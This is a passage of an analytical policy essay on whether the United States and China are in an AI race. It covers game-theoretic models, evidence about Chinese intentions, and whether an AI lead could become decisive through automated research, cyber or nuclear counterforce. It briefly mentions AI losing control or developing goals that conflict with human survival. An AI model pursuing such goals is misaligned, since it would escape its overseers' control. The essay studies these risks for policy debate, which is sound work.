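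The danger, however large, gives a country no reason to hold back once its rival has accelerated. One country racing is enough to create the full danger, c, so the other faces it whatever it does and might as well race. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two countries racing were more dangerous than one.

They also consider a version with many rounds, any of which might bring AGI. The threat of a permanent race can then stop both countries from cheating, if they can detect cheating and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. If AGI is likely to arrive soon, a cheater has little future cooperation to lose, so the repeated game is less encouraging now than it would have been when AGI seemed decades away.

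Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also for RAND, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its basic model, cooperation between the United States and China produces the most economic growth, but sabotage is each side's best policy whatever the other does, so both choose it. The prospect of "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes both make the contest less stable. Repeated play does too, although it can help cooperation in Abraham and colleagues' model, so repetition can't be relied on to produce restraint. Cooperation can become possible only when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI.

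Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find more room for restraint. They value a safe victory at 1, total defeat at 0 and loss of control at −C. In their model, a state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses is less likely to win against a racer, but its victory would be completely safe.

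For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, the formulas give two thresholds for C. Below about 1.6, both states race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each does better to pause only if the other pauses, which is the trust dilemma again. Above about 8.9, each does better to pause even if the other races, so a moratorium no longer depends on trust.

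A C of 1.6 means that the drop from defeat to catastrophe is 1.6 times the drop from victory to defeat. Restraint becomes easier if the loser keeps some of the value of winning. If the loser kept 30%, the thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

The thresholds also move when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both sides chose the same policy. It would then pause, whatever its rival did, once C passed about 1.4. The rival would keep racing until C reached about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses while the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". A lead again allows a state to be cautious, but its caution does not make its rival careful. The laggard would still have about a 38% chance of winning in this example.

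The moratorium in Roussel and colleagues' model is also less strict than it sounds. If both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, without any risk. A real ban would stop both from building it, so it might attract them less than the moratorium in the model does.

They argue that conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people assume, because the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded from 2023 onwards. This evidence shows growing concern, but a moratorium depends on what the people in charge believe, and Trump's opposition to a slowdown is evidence against their argument.

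### The assumption behind the disagreement

Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how much worse it would be to lose control of AI than to lose the race. Armstrong and colleagues assume that defeat can be as bad as disaster, but that disaster can't be worse than total defeat. Roussel and colleagues allow disaster to be many times worse, which is why a moratorium can be in each state's interest in their model. For Abraham and colleagues, the result depends on how bad the danger is compared with the gap between coming first and coming second.

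Permanence matters because it makes defeat closer to being as bad as disaster. If Bessent is right that defeat would be final, a government has little more to lose by risking extinction, but it still has a great deal to lose if a defeated country could recover within a few decades.

The case for restraint against a rival determined to race also depends on whether one side reduces the danger by holding back. Abraham and colleagues assume that one racer is as dangerous as two, so holding back alone achieves nothing. Roussel and colleagues assume that the cautious state might still win, and that its AI would then be safe. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race however large the catastrophe would be. A government could do the same if it thought a catastrophe was equally likely whatever it did. That belief seems too pessimistic, since a second reckless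 project adds another chance for something to go wrong.

A state can also reduce the danger without trusting its rival. Rendall and colleagues suggest that governments share their solutions to the alignment problem, because no state gains if its rival loses control of superintelligence. They point out that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But better alignment would also make a rival's AI more useful, so a government that feared defeat more than disaster might keep its methods secret.

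Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments judge the danger alike, which may be too generous. If one government thinks the danger is small, it can start a race that the other does not want. In the example with a gain of 16 from accelerating alone, suppose Beijing puts the harm from the danger at 40 and Washington puts it at 10. Beijing would hold back if it were more than 40% confident that Washington would do the same. But Washington would race whatever Beijing did, and a Chinese government that knew this would race too.

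## The case that there is no such race

All the models of the race start with two states that want the same prize. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, doubts that China has been trying to win it. In his chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2026), he argues that the story of a Chinese bid for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this conclusion in support of their own doubts.

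Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke (2025), in an article for The Wire China, accept that the United States and China will compete in AI as they do in other fields. But they think China mainly wants the economic growth that would come from using AI widely, and that the race to AGI is among American companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a version of this argument: "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win."

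### Who spread the story

"When the Chips Are Down" (Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, April 2026) traces how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China. One of the co-authors sets out much of the evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. American alarm began in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman sought billions of dollars from the US government for OpenAI, warning American intelligence officials that China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

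Other companies used the same argument against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would leave the country behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions to the Trump administration for the AI Action Plan, and did so in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

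These examples show that companies found the story useful, not that it is false. Altman's claim is the most damaging, because it was a factual claim about a particular Chinese programme. But the State Council's plan was real, and some of the people who shaped the Biden administration's chip controls came from research on catastrophic risks, not from companies with something to sell. Companies have also drawn opposite conclusions from the race. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips, while Nvidia, which makes them, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Lobbying helps to explain why so many people in Washington believe in the race, but judging whether China is racing requires evidence about China.

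### What China is doing

The Chinese government's published plans are good evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. The government does not mention AGI or superintelligence in its AI+ Initiative, the main blueprint for its AI policy, according to Transformer. It wants companies across many industries to use AI, mainly to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems. In its latest Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, it promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Turbov (2026), a researcher at Cambridge, observes that Washington judges leadership in AI by computing power and the performance of the best models, while Beijing judges it by how deeply AI is built into public services and the economy.

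Statements by China's leaders and state media are harder to interpret and deserve little weight, since a country that is behind would gain from persuading the country ahead to slow down whether or not it was racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that in 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, announced an action plan for AI governance that called for "global solidarity". More recently, state media have attacked the whole idea of a race. Liang Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, asks whether the two powers can compete without one trying to dominate the other. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reports Chinese experts' warnings against winner-takes-all thinking.

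Spending is better evidence. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion the Chinese company Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI. The comparison is a little unfair, because Zhipu is a young company and China's largest technology firms spend far more. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution who testified to Congress in April 2026, cites reports that Alibaba would spend more on AI than the $50 billion it had earlier planned. But he also cites a forecast that big American technology companies would invest about $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. If the contest depended only on computing power and AGI, Chan says, the United States "would hold the decisive advantage".

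China's low spending may reflect a shortage of chips more than a lack of ambition, since either would keep spending low. In a paper for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, David Feith (2026) puts American chip production in 2026 at the equivalent of about 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips, and Huawei's at between 62,000 and 160,000. American output would be 43 to 111 times Huawei's, although the comparison leaves out China's other chipmakers and its imports. Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have all said they are short of advanced chips. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (quoted in Hashim, 2025, *Donald Trump is making Chinese AI great again*).

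Chinese companies also talk more openly about AGI than the government does. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build it. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November 2026 some companies were discussing AI that improves itself. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. This matters because most of the fear of a decisive advantage concerns superintelligence. But a company that got AI to do its research might not need much persuading to pursue superintelligence too.

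An article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further the same month. It warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that conflict with what people want and threaten human survival. The China scholar Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers took the article as the journal's own view. It did not call for a slowdown, but it makes it harder to argue that senior people in China regard superintelligence as an American fantasy. In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke could still write that most influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close.

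Researchers at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, challenge the "no race" view most directly. They agree that China is ahead in spreading AI through society, but say it has "by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". China supports large language models, AI modelled on the brain, links between brains and computers, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Transformer treats the interest in embodied AI as a sign that Chinese scientists have a different idea of AGI and are less committed to the American route. CSET sees it as another route to AGI, and several of the Chinese scientists it cites think embodied AI is the most likely way to reach an early form of AGI. If they are right, some of China's practical work with robots and factories is also AGI research, and a government plan full of applications doesn't show that the government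 has no interest in AGI.

This does not amount to a crash programme. Transformer reports no concerted attempt by Beijing to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state project would need. Beijing is also supporting several kinds of research, as one would expect of a government that was unsure which would work and in no great hurry.

### The proposed export controls

Another reason to doubt that a race is under way, according to Rendall and colleagues, is that AI lacks the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. China has since moved slightly towards such controls. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, AI agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft rules would cover running a restricted model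 on computers abroad, but not foreigners' use of one through a website or an app. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), from the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that exporters must register sales of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

Because of its exemptions, the draft does not look like an attempt to guard a decisive lead. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for companies that publish their models for anyone to download. A government would be unlikely to make its best models easier to give away if it thought they could settle who dominates the world. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

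However, openness suits a country that is behind, because it wins users and goodwill while there is no lead to protect. A government with a licensing system could later refuse licences. The draft is therefore better evidence of what China wants now than of what it would do if its companies moved ahead.

### What the United States is doing

American officials talk as though they are in a race. "The U.S. cannot lose to China in the AI arms race," Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says in a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). In September 2026, President Trump ruled out combining the two countries' AI efforts, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

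Yet the same administration has repeatedly loosened its controls on chips. In December 2025 it drew criticism for agreeing to let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful AI chip though not Nvidia's newest, to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently tried to race either. It is a strong sign, because Chinese companies say chips are what they lack most, and selling them makes little sense if Bessent is right that defeat would be final.

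One explanation is that officials mean something else by winning. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said victory would mean that "the world runs on the American technology stack". On that view, it is better for Chinese AI to depend on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. Selling chips to China makes sense if the contest is for customers, but it would give China the means to catch up in a race to superintelligence.

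The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that some officials saw no strategy in the administration's earlier deals with Nvidia and another chipmaker, AMD. The president had weakened the National Security Council and other bodies that used to direct export controls, so policy followed his wishes. Meanwhile, tens of thousands of licence applications were stuck, which also kept chips and tools from Chinese companies. If the government approved some sales for the money and blocked others through neglect, it was not pursuing a race very systematically.

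Still, American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, and several openly aim to build superintelligence. If one succeeded, China would have to deal with the result whether or not Washington had planned it.

### Gibbons on the Manhattan Project

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. She cites the congressional commission's proposal and Energy Secretary Chris Wright's description of the AI race in 2025 as "Manhattan Project 2". She thinks a closer look at the comparison shows that the American government needs more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, whereas people who think of the Manhattan Project usually conclude that it needs to hurry.

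Gibbons finds the comparison useful on one point. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and she sees a similar concern about the heads of AI companies. But unlike a nuclear weapon, which kills when a government uses it, a released model would do its harm later, when some of its many users turned it to biological weapons, cyberattacks or fraud.

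This difference is a good reason to distrust the Manhattan Project as a model for policy. The project's leaders had to make a weapon work before an enemy did, and the weapon then stayed in the government's hands. If the main danger is what people do with AI after its release, building it first does not remove that danger, and hurrying leaves less time to prepare. Her argument is weaker against Aschenbrenner, who fears what a hostile state would do with superintelligence. Someone could agree with her about misuse and still want the United States to be ahead.

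### How the story could come true

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction dangerous because he thinks it could become self-fulfilling. If Chinese leaders believe that America is racing to dominate them, they may feel they have to race too. There is some evidence that American rhetoric has this effect. The AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", came out in 2025 during a conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant complained that it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. After Trump ordered officials to say "Super Intelligence", the Chinese analyst Mei Yang (2026) read the change as a sign that America was turning AI into a project of national strategic competition. The views of one participant and one analyst are not government policy, but governments do hear from such people.

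The warning also means that his claim that there is no race may not stay true. Each year that American leaders say there is one, China has more reason to act as if there is, so he must keep updating his evidence about Chinese intentions.

### Why an undeclared race may still be a race

People who think there is a race reply that published plans reveal little about a government's intentions. A state that hoped for a decisive advantage would be foolish to announce it, and no public plan mentioned the original Manhattan Project. This is true, but it means that no public statement could count as evidence against a race. Physical evidence is more useful. Katzke and Futerman argued that the United States could not hide the data centres and electricity that a superintelligence project would need, and China would face much the same problem.

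Intentions can also change faster than arsenals or factories. Beijing might decide next year that superintelligence is possible and that it cannot let America alone have it. The *Qiushi* article suggests that the idea that superintelligence is possible has already reached the Party. But China would still need the chips, and on Feith's figures it would begin such a race with a small fraction of America's production. That gives Washington some protection if it is wrong about Chinese intentions, though large sales of H200s to China would reduce that protection.

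An arms race does not require both sides to want the same thing or admit to racing. Each side need only build up partly in response to the other. The Biden administration restricted chip exports to China in 2022 partly because some of its members feared Chinese AGI. In 2024 China's leaders made overcoming the country's technological "chokepoints" a national aim, and the next year Sacks used the release of DeepSeek's model to argue for less regulation in the United States. This looks like an arms race even if China wanted only better factories. Ferguson believes that the superpowers' race is real and that only money and physical limits constrain it. Mistaken fears of a German bomb and a Soviet lead in missiles drove real weapons programmes in the past.

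Ó hÉigeartaigh seems to be right about the narrower claim that nobody has shown that the Chinese state is sprinting toward superintelligence. That matters a great deal if the two countries are in a trust dilemma. But Washington would need confidence in what China would do over several years as AI became much more powerful, and China's present plans are only a modest guide to that.

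## Whether a lead in AI could become decisive and lasting

How much China's future intentions matter depends on what a lead in AI would let a country do. Advocates of racing have suggested four ways a country could turn a lead into dominance. It might use AI to speed up its own AI research, outgrow its rival's economy, break into its rival's computers, or find and destroy its rival's nuclear weapons. Faster research only widens the lead, so the leader would still need one of the other three to dominate a nuclear power.

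### Faster AI research

An intelligence explosion would require AI to do most of the work of AI research, which involves much more than writing code. The leader would also need enough chips to run many AI researchers and test their ideas. Better software might arrive within months, but adding hardware takes longer. The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres.

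The evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research is mixed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete, mainly in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. But in October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

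METR and Anthropic disagree partly because METR measures what models can do, while Anthropic measures how much of the work AI does. Neither measures how fast research advances. If the steps of a research project must be done in order and AI does 26% of them instantly, the other 74% still take as long as before, so the project goes only about 35% faster (1 ÷ 0.74). A fourfold speed-up would require AI to take over at least three-quarters of the work. Anthropic also relied on its own models' ratings. AI may well be speeding up research, but nobody has shown that this is giving one developer a lead that its rivals can't close.

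A rival's obvious response is to copy the leader. A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that if the leader were progressing 100 times faster than normal, copying would be too slow, because the rival's spies and engineers would still be working at human speed. This is a good argument about reverse-engineering a new product. It is weaker for the theft of a finished model, because at that speed even a model stolen a month late would contain more than eight years of ordinary progress, though the thief would still need the chips to run it.

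### Faster economic growth

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* asks whether the leading country could gain a decisive advantage by growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. One of its arguments depends on superexponential growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. If two economies follow the same path a year apart, the leader stays 5% ahead when both grow at a steady 5% a year, but its percentage lead keeps widening if growth accelerates.

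The leader would have to build factories, power stations and probably huge numbers of robots. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it grew by 10% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would take almost 17 years to produce more than the rest of the world combined. At 30% a year it would take less than five years, but no large economy has ever grown nearly that fast.

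Sytsma argues that a country could also widen its lead without an intelligence explosion. A country that uses AI more widely than its rival learns more about how to improve the technology, and better AI encourages wider use. The profits pay for more hardware. He calls the result a decisive economic advantage, meaning that the gap keeps widening until the rival can't restore the balance by changing its policies.

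In a simplified version of his model, the leader is ahead both in the quality of its AI and in how widely it uses it. Suppose that, left alone, each gap would shrink at a rate of 20% a year as the follower catches up. But the gap in use also adds to the gap in quality at a rate β, and the gap in quality adds to the gap in use at a rate ρ. If neither side is short of hardware, the gaps widen when

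β × ρ > 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

The follower would catch up if β and ρ were both 0.1, but would fall further and further behind if both were 0.3. Sytsma has no historical evidence for either number, so he lets both vary from 0 to 1. About 83% of the combinations in that range are above the threshold in this example. How often leads become permanent in such a model therefore depends heavily on the range he chose. He also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that its developers keep it under control.

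In Sytsma's simulations, the follower does best to respond early, because investment and other countermeasures achieve much more while the economic gap is small. These measures can delay or prevent a lead that comes from wider use of AI and reinvestment, but they usually do little against an intelligence explosion that is already under way.

Even an enormous economic lead might not give the leader control over its rival. The political scientist James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives the example of North Korea, whose economy is tiny compared with America's but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, a country with such a small economy would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it.

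### Cyber superiority

Attacking a rival's computers would require the least construction. The leader would need AI that could find and exploit flaws in military networks, and a way to reach those networks. It might have both within months of building a capable enough model. It would then have to disable enough systems at once and take advantage of the disruption before the rival recovered.

Fearon thinks disrupting a target's communications could greatly help a conventional attack, at least in the short run. Against nuclear forces, it would mostly delay retaliation, because the target could restore its communications and strike back unless the attacker followed up by destroying the weapons or overthrowing the government.

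The rival could make such an attack harder by disconnecting its nuclear systems more thoroughly from outside networks and by using printed tables of random codes alongside encryption. It could also use AI to find flaws in its own software, but if its AI were several months behind, it might miss flaws that the leader's AI could find. Fearon adds that if each side suspected the other had penetrated its systems, both might be more reluctant to start any complicated military operation.

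### Finding and intercepting nuclear weapons

The most direct way to escape nuclear retaliation would be to destroy almost all of a rival's weapons and intercept the rest. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that expense, not physics, has so far made this impossible. The attacker has to:

- prevent the rival from launching its missiles when it detects the attack;
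- find and destroy its submarines and mobile launchers within minutes;
- destroy its missile silos, which usually takes an almost direct hit;
- intercept any missiles that survive.

Its leaders would also have to overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks that more accurate missiles with smaller warheads might weaken the taboo, because the strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

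He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s. The leader could then build a large network of radar satellites to detect the wakes of moving submarines. Satellites with lasers would help in clear weather, and underwater drones would follow the submarines once they were found. The leader would also keep tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar network in 2028.

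Pimpale's own figures do not quite support a tenfold saving. In the accounts he uses, from the space companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and overheads make up about 50 to 70% of spending. If AI did all that work at no cost, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, the remaining spending, which includes materials and physical labour, would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80%. Pimpale replies that components would become cheaper too. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

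Interceptors are a harder case. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, until AI cuts the interceptor's cost a hundredfold, to $100,000. If AI cut it only tenfold, the interceptor would cost as much as the missile, and the other side could regain the advantage with cheap decoys. The illustration also assumes that the follower's costs do not fall. If the follower's AI were only months behind, its costs should fall soon after the leader's.

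### Fearon's case that deterrence would survive

Fearon argues that AGI, or even superintelligence, is unlikely to let a state conquer a nuclear power. The leading state would need either a reliable disarming strike or an almost perfect defence against nuclear attack. A disarming strike would involve thousands of steps that have to go right the first time, and nobody could rehearse it realistically. If an attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, it would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all.

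The target could also make the problem harder, even without AGI of its own. It could add decoys, keep bombers in the air or move its submarines to large lakes, beyond the reach of an enemy's anti-submarine forces. It could also choose between plans of attack by tossing a coin, which no intelligence could predict. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly argues that in war generally, even a perfect intelligence can lose to an opponent that has learned to be unpredictable. But random choices conceal only the target's decisions and would not hide its submarines from satellites.

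If missile defence became very good, a state could deliver its weapons in other ways. Fearon suggests smuggling small nuclear devices into the enemy's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or hiding weapons on the seabed. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

The main weakness in Fearon's argument is that he considers the strike and the defence separately. Pimpale combines them. In the example with 100 launchers, the attacker should expect about one to survive, and its defences would have to stop only that launcher's missiles. An imperfect strike and an imperfect defence might therefore be enough together. Hidden bombs would defeat both, but they would also endanger their owner, which could lose control of one or start a war if the enemy found it.

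Others doubt that even superintelligence could fully disarm a rival. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* discusses a plan to block missile launchers with tiny drones carrying explosives, and says dozens of warheads might survive. Disarming China alone would also not be enough for world domination. Pimpale's earlier article, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, counts a successful strike as a decisive strategic advantage only if it disarms all other states at once, so an American government would have to disarm Russia too.

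It is hard to know how far such limits would hold. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures in national security and found "deep technical uncertainty"; experts could not rule out very different futures. Fearon admits that nobody can properly define a superintelligence beyond anything people can now conceive of. He also makes an exception for AI that could control the minds of a rival's leaders, though he thinks this unlikely.

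Pruet and his co-authors conclude from recent AI research that deep learning will solve any problem for which people can measure success, given enough data and computing power. AI could therefore greatly improve submarine detection, because engineers can measure whether a sensor has found a submarine. But the only way to measure whether a whole disarming strike would work is to launch one. So Fearon seems right that a sensible government would not be confident in such a strike, but its rival might still have good reason to worry about its own submarines.

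The rival would probably have years to respond. The leader could hardly hide the launch of tens of thousands of interceptors, and the rival could build more missiles in the meantime. If the rival waited too long, each new missile might cost more than the weapons needed to defeat it. Pimpale also considers a treaty, which he sees little reason for the leader to sign, and sabotage of the leader's AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reports an American proposal to consider attacking Chinese data centres.

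### Gaining power without dominating

A lead in AI could be valuable even if it fell well short of a decisive advantage. In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a framework for thinking about how the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence as AGI develops. This is more useful than asking only who would win, because a country could gain in one way and lose in another. For example, its economy might grow faster than its rival's while the rival's new missiles left it less secure.

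AI could greatly change a war over Taiwan without allowing either side to dominate the other. Fearon thinks that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on the island. American forces could reduce this danger by dispersing their missiles and keeping them mobile. Fearon expects AI to favour defenders overall, because an army has to expose itself to take territory. New weapons would also take time to reach either army.

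Nuclear weapons also limit what a stronger army can achieve in a crisis. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more may outbid the side with better weapons. A Chinese government that cared more about Taiwan than Washington did could therefore resist American pressure even if it were well behind in AI.

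### How long leads have lasted

Bostrom's table of past technology races in *Superintelligence* suggests that the second country usually follows within a few months to a few years. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite about four months after the Soviet Union. But these lags measure the time to a first success, and a country with one bomb or satellite may still be years from matching the leader's forces.

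The gap in AI is near the short end of that range. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, published in 2025, put the best Chinese models "only months behind" their American counterparts and attributed China's progress to both its own innovation and theft of intellectual property. Chinese models were still some months behind in December 2026. American companies had kept their lead but had not extended it to several years, despite a large advantage in chips.

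At the current pace, even a few months' lead means a large gap in capability. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found, the AI of a developer six months behind can complete tasks only about a third as long as the leader's can.

Copying also becomes easier once developers know that something is possible. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that one side could break away only if it made a "defensible breakthrough", one that others could not soon reproduce. A secret method would be hard to keep for long if researchers changed jobs or spies stole it, but a breakthrough that needed far more chips than China could obtain might preserve a lead for much longer.

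### What happens to a six-month lead

Suppose one country is six months ahead and AI capability doubles every six months, which is roughly the recent pace of software progress in Sytsma's report. The leader starts out twice as capable as the follower, a gap of one doubling. Let f be the yearly rate at which the lead increases itself, because better AI does better research, and let c be the yearly rate at which copying closes it. After t years,

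gap in doublings = e^((f − c) × t).

The leader is then 2^gap times as capable as the follower.

| Feedback minus copying (f − c) | Leader's advantage after 2 years | Leader's advantage after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 0 | 2 times | 2 times |
| +0.1 | 2.3 times | 3.1 times |
| +0.5 | 6.6 times | about 4,600 times |

The three nonzero rates come from Sytsma, who uses −0.25 for a world in which AI progress hits a wall, +0.1 for an example of an intelligence explosion, and +0.5 as his upper limit. At −0.25, if the pace of progress stays the same, the follower is less than two months behind after five years. At +0.1, the lead lasts and grows, but a threefold advantage in capability might not overcome a nuclear deterrent.

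The figure of 4,600 deserves little trust. To reach his upper limit, Sytsma assumes that automated research makes the leader's software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress counts towards overall quality, and that copying and other forms of catch-up remove three-quarters of the gain. These assumptions give a fixed yearly addition to the lead. But in his equation the addition grows with the lead, so AI would have to speed up research by ever larger amounts. With a fixed addition, the leader would be about 24 times as capable after five years. That would still be a huge lead, so a country can't rely on copying alone if only its rival has automated AI research.

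### What a state would do with a one-year lead

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks supporters of racing what they would do after winning. He supposes that the United States reaches AGI a year or two before China. The American success would show everyone else that AGI was possible and give them a reason to hurry. China might declare a national emergency and build its own within a year.

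Gwern writes that in that year the United States could hack China's AI projects, seek international approval to bomb them, share its AI with China, or simply enjoy faster growth until China caught up. He wants supporters to say which they would choose and why a government would do it. He does not accept "ask the AGI" as a plan, because the AGI might recommend an option the government had already refused to consider.

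Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States spend some of its lead on safety and then offer China a deal. But a year of 10% growth would leave the American economy only 10% larger, and Pimpale does not expect weapons that could threaten China's deterrent until the mid-2030s. If the lead did not grow, China could refuse the deal and wait.

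## How often arms races have ended in war, and why they might

A state that is falling behind, as China might be if America had a one-year lead in AI, can arm faster or attack before the gap grows. Scholars have three main theories of how arms races lead to war. In the spiral theory, each side's arming frightens the other into arming more. In deterrence theory, the danger comes from arming too little. In the preventive theory, a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later.

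### Richardson's spiral

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist and pacifist, wrote the spiral as two equations. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, give them as

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, while a and b measure how much the cost of its own arms slows its buildup. Each country's hostility, g or h, makes it arm even if the other has no weapons.

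The race settles at a stable level if ab > kl, meaning cost restrains the two countries more than fear drives them. Near this threshold, a small increase in fear can lead to many more weapons. Suppose a and b are both 0.2 a year, k and l are 0.1, and g and h are 1. Each country ends up with 10 units of arms. If k and l rise to 0.18, each ends up with 50. At 0.22, both keep arming without limit.

Governments also react late, because intelligence, debate and construction all take time. Faria and Martynyuk show that a long enough delay can make arms levels swing more and more widely when they would otherwise have settled. In the example with k and l at 0.1, their formula gives a limit of a little over five years. The equations describe how countries arm, not when they fight, so they don't support Faria and Martynyuk's conclusion that peace is impossible beyond such a limit.

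The naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 shows both halves of the model. Germany began building a large battle fleet in the late 1890s, and Britain, which depended on its navy, responded by building more ships. In 1909, fearing that Germany was secretly speeding up its shipbuilding, the British government decided to build eight large warships instead of four. But cost mattered too, and by 1912 Germany was giving priority to its army. The naval race had slowed by the time a crisis in the Balkans led to war. The race had soured relations between the two countries, which probably made Britain readier to fight, but out-of-control shipbuilding did not start the war.

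The countries in Richardson's model react mechanically, whereas real governments can think ahead. A later model by Fearon lets them choose. Two similar states arm until neither could gain enough from a sudden build-up to make an attack worthwhile, and the race ends in a stable peace. But if they expect that reaching this point would cost too much, they fight at the outset. Peace is more likely when military technology favours defence. If the states differ enough, for example in the size of their economies, the race may end in peace or war.

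### Deterrence, and how to tell which theory applies

Deterrence theory is much older than Richardson's theory and is usually summed up by the Roman advice to prepare for war if you want peace. Suppose conquering a neighbour would be worth 100 to an aggressor, which has a 60% chance of winning and would suffer losses of 40 in the war. On average, attacking would leave it 20 better off. If the neighbour arms, cutting the aggressor's chance of winning to 40% and raising its losses to 50, the aggressor should expect to end up 10 worse off and has no reason to attack.

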